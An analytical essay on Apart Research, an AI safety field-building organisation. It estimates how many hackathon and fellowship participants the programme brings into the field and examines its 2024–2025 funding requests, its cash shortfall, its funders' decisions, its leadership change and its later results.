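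An outside evaluation of AI Safety Camp, a similar programme that puts newcomers into small project teams with a mentor, gives some idea of what share of participants such a programme can realistically bring into the field. The camp's organisers commissioned the evaluation, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, in 2024. Arb looked up 101 past participants and found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something since, not counting their camp project. After removing people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, Arb was left with eight, or 7.9 percent, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

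Arb's survey shows how much the result depends on who replies. Four of 24 respondents (17 percent) called the camp pivotal. If none of the people who didn't reply felt the same way, the figure falls to 1.6 percent of all 249 participants. Arb settled on an estimate of 5 to 10 percent.

The same rate among Apart's 105 fellows would be five to ten people. Arb also found that 8 of its 21 apparent successes held up when checked, and the same proportion of Apart's 26 placements would be about ten. Neither calculation is strong evidence on its own, since Arb counted publications and Apart counts jobs. Arb also had no control group, and Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclosed that Arb's directors were alumni of the camp. But five to ten seems a more sensible guess than 26.

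Giving Apart some credit for participants entering the field seems more sensible than giving it none. A member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that surveys and many conversations suggest programmes like Apart's had large effects on people now in the field. That evidence covers many programmes besides Apart, and it comes from a team that funds them.

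### How Apart could find out

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who just got into a programme with people who just missed out. The two groups should be about equally able and motivated, so a later difference in their careers is probably due to the programme. Most of the outcomes, such as where people work and what they have published, are public.

Such a comparison might well favour Apart. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?* compared fellows with finalists in four US programmes, using data on more than 2,000 applicants. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than the finalists to hold a government job.

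Apart already has much of what it would need, since a jury reviews every hackathon project and staff decide who continues. But only 45 people had been through the Studio by November 2025, so Apart would probably have to pool its data with other programmes. In the discussion of the audit, someone who works with ML4Good, another training programme, objected that most of the impact comes from the few best participants, who are never near the cutoff. When another commenter raised a similar concern, Thomas-Walters answered that the best candidates are also the most likely to have succeeded anyway. This answer is less convincing for Apart, whose best candidate may be an engineer in another industry who is unknown in AI safety.

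The comparison would also not measure the effect of the hackathons themselves, because the teams on both sides of the cutoff attended one. The most useful evidence of that effect so far is how new the participants are to the field. At the Bogotá site in 2026, 13 people answered a survey before the event. Two had published AI safety work, and nine had at most taken a course or read about the subject. It is hard to believe that all nine were about to enter the field anyway. But the local organiser, an unpaid volunteer with a full-time job, found that people wanted to keep working after the weekend and that there was not enough time to support them.

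## How much money did Apart ask for, why did it run short, and what happened next?

Apart asked for $452,000 in late 2024 and for $954,800 in June 2025, when its money was about to run out. It seems to have run short mainly because it grew to eight full-time posts during 2024, while its income would have paid for about five. Esben Kran, its co-founder, also pointed to the decisions of two funders, the LTFF and Open Philanthropy, but much of that account rests on his word. Apart survived with about half its staff.

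### The request of late 2024

Apart Research wanted the $452,000 for the four months from December 2024 to March 2025. It divided the sum like this:

- Staff, including advisers and contractors: $284,000.
- Research and administration: $83,000 for computing, an office, software and the fees of a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles a smaller project's accounts and legal status.
- Publications and events: $46,000, much of it for travel to conferences.
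- Buffer for unexpected costs: $39,000.

This comes to $113,000 a month. In the previous twelve months, Apart had raised "over $500,000", or a little more than $42,000 a month, so it was asking for most of a year's income to cover four months. Its funders in that period included the LTFF, the Foresight Institute and ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander. The ACX grant was $59,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant 8VuuKW2qgl*.

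The extra money was meant to fund growth in 2025, when Apart wanted to let more than 2,000 people test their fit for AI safety research and to support over 200 fellows. The fellowship target was much more ambitious than the other, since Apart had 35 fellows in the third quarter of 2024 and many stayed longer than a quarter.

On the EA Forum, Apart Research described an even larger goal, which was to raise enough to run the lab through 2025 and 2026. Two years at $113,000 a month would cost about $2.7 million. It also put prices on the smaller projects it offered to individual donors:

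| Project | Price |
| --- | --- |
| New website and public training materials | $7,000–25,000 |
| Conference travel for a second member of each team | $20,000 |
| Outreach to under-represented professional groups | $10,000–20,000 |
| Extensions of finished research projects | $15,000–30,000 |

All four together would have cost $52,000 to $95,000, less than one month of the main budget. They were additions to Apart's existing work, so funding them would not have paid the existing staff. Listing additions suited a thread about extra funding, but it gave readers little idea that Apart might be unable to pay for its core programmes seven months later.

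It is unclear how much the late-2024 appeal raised. The best evidence is that Apart Research later reported an income of about $680,000 for the twelve months before June 2025. It named the SFF, Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as sources. Small donors probably contributed very little.

### Why the money ran out in June

Apart's two budgets are easiest to compare by the month. Both are for eight full-time posts.

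| Cost per month | Late-2024 request | Mid-2025 request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | $71,000 | $57,600 |
| Other costs | about $32,000 | about $22,000 |
| Buffer | about $10,000 | none |
| Total | $113,000 | about $80,000 |

By mid-2025, Apart had cut its monthly request by 30 percent without reducing the number of staff positions, partly by dropping the buffer. Staff costs also fell by almost a fifth, perhaps because Apart paid people less or used fewer contractors, whom the earlier figure included.

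An income of $680,000 a year is about $57,000 a month, so even the cheaper budget would have left Apart about $275,000 short over a year. After the other costs in that budget, the income would have paid for slightly fewer than five posts. This is a rough estimate because the budgets show planned spending, and Apart may have spent less. If some of the $680,000 was restricted to particular projects, though, even less was available for salaries.

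Apart's funders also changed from one year to the next. It named the LTFF, Foresight and ACX for the year before its late-2024 appeal, and three different funders for the year before June 2025. This suggests that Apart could not count on any one of them for its basic costs, though some may have renewed their grants, since the first list was incomplete and the two periods overlap by several months.

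### The campaign of June 2025

Apart Research told donors on Manifund that its funding would expire in June 2025. The campaign itself closed on 30 June, so it had almost no time to find money elsewhere if the appeal failed. The $954,800 would cover twelve months:

- Salaries would take $691,200, or 73 percent.
- Travel would take $102,000. In an early version of the page, Apart described this mainly as team travel, and it later added that the money also paid for fellows to present their work.
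- Other programme costs, such as research software and support for fellows, would take $54,000.
- Office rent, subscriptions and similar expenses would take $60,000.
- Apart's fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, would receive $47,600, about 5 percent of the total.

Apart set four milestones for donors who wanted to know what a smaller total would achieve:

| Total raised | What Apart would do |
| --- | --- |
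| $120,000 | Cut staff and all programmes, but keep a presence in the field and work on automated tools for research and field-building |
| $238,700 | Continue research and events for three months |
| $477,400 | Continue until the end of 2025 |
| $954,800 | Continue into 2026 |

The second and third milestones are exactly a quarter and half of the annual budget. They are based on Apart keeping all eight posts until the money ran out. Apart gave donors no plan to run a smaller version of its programmes for longer, though it ended up doing roughly that.

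The public response on Manifund was slow. With three weeks to go, ten people had pledged $346 in total, though Apart was also collecting donations through its own website, which this figure excludes. Manifund would pay out nothing unless pledges reached $10,000, and the donor who opened the EA Forum discussion asked why Apart had set the minimum so high. A minimum makes some sense for an organisation that may close, because donors get their money back if too few others give. But $10,000 would have covered only about four days at the budgeted rate, so it gave donors little protection.

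### Kran's explanation

The same donor asked whether Apart had suddenly lost a major grant, why it had no cash reserve, and whether it had hired too fast. Kran said the immediate cause was that the LTFF had turned down an application. Apart had expected it to succeed because it had done better than planned with its previous LTFF grant, and had not realised that the LTFF was itself short of money.

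Kran said that the LTFF's assessor rated the application second highest among their grants, and that the fund rejected it only because of its size. If this is right, the rejection is weak evidence about the quality of Apart's work. But nobody from the LTFF confirmed it in the discussion, and one assessor's high rating may not reflect the whole fund's view.

Kran gave several other reasons:

- Open Philanthropy had given less than Apart hoped, and had engaged little with its applications. Apart often learned about a funder's doubts only after the decision, when it was too late to answer them.
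- Funders took a long time to reply, which he called normal in the field. This was his main explanation for why the campaign started so late.
- Apart could get restricted grants fairly easily, from sources such as Schmidt Sciences, the Foresight Institute and OpenAI's non-profit. These paid for particular research projects and did not solve the problem of paying for the organisation as a whole.
- Cuts to public science funding in the United States had sent more applicants to private funders.

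An organisation that relies on restricted grants can publish papers, win sponsors and still be unable to pay its staff. Apart's hackathons and fellowship need staff all year to recruit participants, organise reviews and manage teams. A grant for one study of language models might pay for the computing and a researcher, but it usually doesn't cover much of this other work.

Kran also listed things Apart could have done differently, the most serious being its hiring. Apart had expected its funding to keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024, and expected funding for AI safety to grow as AI became more capable and the problem more urgent. Kran conceded that it might have been better for Apart to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer.

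In his defence, he wrote that the budget had grown by no more than 50 percent from the previous year. But Apart's income rose by at most 36 percent between the two periods it reported, and its team doubled during 2024. Apart's own figures support the donor's suspicion that it had grown too fast.

The other mistakes were mostly about fundraising. Kran thought Apart should have spent more time with funders in San Francisco and London, followed those funders' finances more closely, and told the effective altruism and AI safety communities more about its results. It had also given too little space to personal stories in its applications. He also wanted to find donors outside AI safety, but estimated that this usually takes two years.

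After this list, Kran still concluded that Apart had "acted as well as we could" and called the campaign's late start a minor point. I don't find this convincing. If new donors take two years to win over, three or four weeks is very little time to raise a year's budget.

He never directly answered the question about reserves, saying instead that other AI safety organisations, which he didn't name, depend on the same few funders and face similar gaps. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why Apart had so little saved. The late-2024 budget partly explains it, since its buffer would have lasted about ten days. Even if donors had fully funded that request, Apart would have reached April without a real reserve.

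Kran also argued that people in AI safety take rejections by funders too seriously. He wrote that many early investors passed on Airbnb and Amazon, and that funders repeatedly turned down Katalin Karikó, whose research led to mRNA vaccines. These examples show that funders can be badly wrong, but not how often, because people remember the rejected projects that later succeeded and forget most of the others.

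### Did Open Philanthropy withdraw?

One commenter suspected that Open Philanthropy had stopped supporting Apart and that other funders had followed. The commenter believed the same had happened to the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group that had apparently run out of money, but said this was unconfirmed. Someone else disputed the claim about the Center, saying they knew of funders who were willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy and had decided not to fund the group for their own reasons. They had no information about Apart.

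Kran replied that Open Philanthropy "has not pulled any funding". It had made a few smaller grants over the years, which he called pivotal, though they were a minority of Apart's income. The available records are more consistent with his account than with the rumour. Open Philanthropy confirms two grants totalling $130,050 for four hackathons, and Apart named it in the campaign as one of the past year's three funders.

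Those two grants averaged about $32,500 per hackathon, almost three times the highest direct cost that Apart quoted to donors in late 2024. Some of the money may have paid for staff or follow-up work.

The harder question is why Open Philanthropy did not give more. It was not short of money for field-building. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, publishes a list of awards, and the spring of 2025 was a generous one for organisations similar to Apart. According to Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"*, they included:

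- $25.6 million in June for BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety.
- $6.65 million in April for FAR.AI's field-building.
- $1.7 million in April for PIBBSS, a summer fellowship that Apart's Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier had once attended.
- $954,911 in June for ML4Good's training camps, which happens to be within $111 of what Apart was asking for.

The grants to BlueDot and ML4Good, which both teach newcomers, cast doubt on one forum commenter's guess that Open Philanthropy was moving money away from early-career programmes. One grant supports that guess, however. Non-Trivial, which runs research programmes for teenagers, received $916,374 as an "exit grant", the kind a funder makes when it ends its support.

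So Open Philanthropy may have thought that other programmes were better, or it may have known too little about Apart to make a large grant. Kran favoured the second explanation and said that grant-makers had been "quite excited" whenever Apart had a longer conversation with them. Open Philanthropy did not join the discussion, so a donor in June 2025 could not tell whether the largest funder in the field had looked closely at Apart and decided against it.

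### A change of leadership and a smaller team

Apart was also changing its leadership during the campaign. Kran had been co-director in late 2024, but the campaign page listed him only as a co-founder and adviser. Hoelscher-Obermaier was now research director, and the page named no chief executive.

When Austin Chen of Manifund raised the subject, Apart Research said that Kran had become chairman of the board and interim chief executive. His main task was to find a replacement with the help of the board, Hoelscher-Obermaier and Jaime Raldúa, a machine learning engineer who had joined the leadership team. He was also building Seldon, a for-profit "sister organization" working on the security of advanced AI.

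Apart did not link Kran's move to the lack of money. But it was asking donors to rescue an organisation whose founder was leaving its daily management, and it should have said so on the campaign page. By November, Apart was calling Kran its "previous CEO".

By then the team had shrunk to about four full-time staff. When Apart Research described its progress that month, it gave no total for the June campaign, so the result has to be estimated from what Apart kept running. Four positions at the mid-2025 rate, plus the other costs in that budget, would come to about $51,000 a month, or roughly $250,000 over five months, a little above the second milestone. Apart must have raised about that much from donors, grants and sponsors combined, unless it also cut travel and other costs deeply.

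The smaller team kept running hackathons. Apart reported five from June to November, including one with BlueDot that had more than 1,000 participants, 15 local sites and over $20,000 in prizes from sponsors. This pace of about one a month was somewhat slower than between the start of 2024 and mid-2025, when Apart added 23. Apart had told Chen it planned to hold them more often.

The Studio slowed down far more. It took in 40 people between December 2024 and mid-2025, but only about five more by November. A shortage mainly of staff would explain this, since a weekend event can grow without many more organisers, but someone has to read and discuss every research proposal. Apart said it was operating at capacity and had more qualified applicants than it could support.

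It asked donors to pay for three hires in 2026:

- About $80,000 would pay for communications support.
- About $90,000 would pay for another research project manager.
- About $100,000 would pay for an engineer to help teams scale up their experiments.

A year earlier, Apart had employed a communications specialist and an engineer in this role. Two of the three hires would therefore have restored posts it seems to have lost, and all three would have brought it back to about seven staff.

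### How the 2025 targets turned out

By its own way of counting, Apart reached its target of 2,000 participants. The total rose by around 2,900, from about 2,100 in autumn 2024 to more than 5,000 in November 2025. More than a third of these people came from one hackathon with BlueDot.

Apart fell far short of its target of 200 fellows. It reported 105 fellows for its entire history and had already counted 24 of them by late 2023, so at most 81 could have joined in 2025. The actual number was lower, because many of those 81 joined in 2024. Apart reported the same total of 105 in mid-2025 and in November. At least one new project had entered the fellowship in the meantime, so Apart may not have updated the figure.

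Apart had already lowered this goal before the staff cuts. In the June campaign, it aimed to support at least 30 fellows at a time for three to six months each, or about 60 to 120 people a year. The original target depended on funding that Apart probably did not receive in full, so missing it is not a sign that the fellowship was badly run. But the original target was unrealistic for an organisation that had raised a little over $500,000 the previous year.

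Research output held up better. Apart wanted 10 to 15 papers in the twelve months after June 2025, and it had at least five by November, most of them at workshops. If workshop papers count, it was on course. But most of this work probably began before the cuts, since a fellowship project takes several months and review takes more time. A fall in the number of papers would only show in 2026.

### Apart in 2026

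Apart was still running events at the start of 2026. On its Meetup page, it advertised a technical AI governance hackathon in Berkeley from 30 January to 1 February, about ways to track the hardware and training of advanced AI systems. The Global South hackathon, with a site in Bogotá, also took place in 2026. The Berkeley location fits Kran's view that Apart needed to be closer to funders in the San Francisco area, though he was talking about meeting grant-makers, not holding events.

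Apart's financial position is much less clear. It must have had some money to hold events, but hackathons are the cheapest part of its work and sponsors often help pay for them. A better sign of recovery would be new staff for the Studio and the fellowship, or a grant for general running costs that lasts longer than a year.
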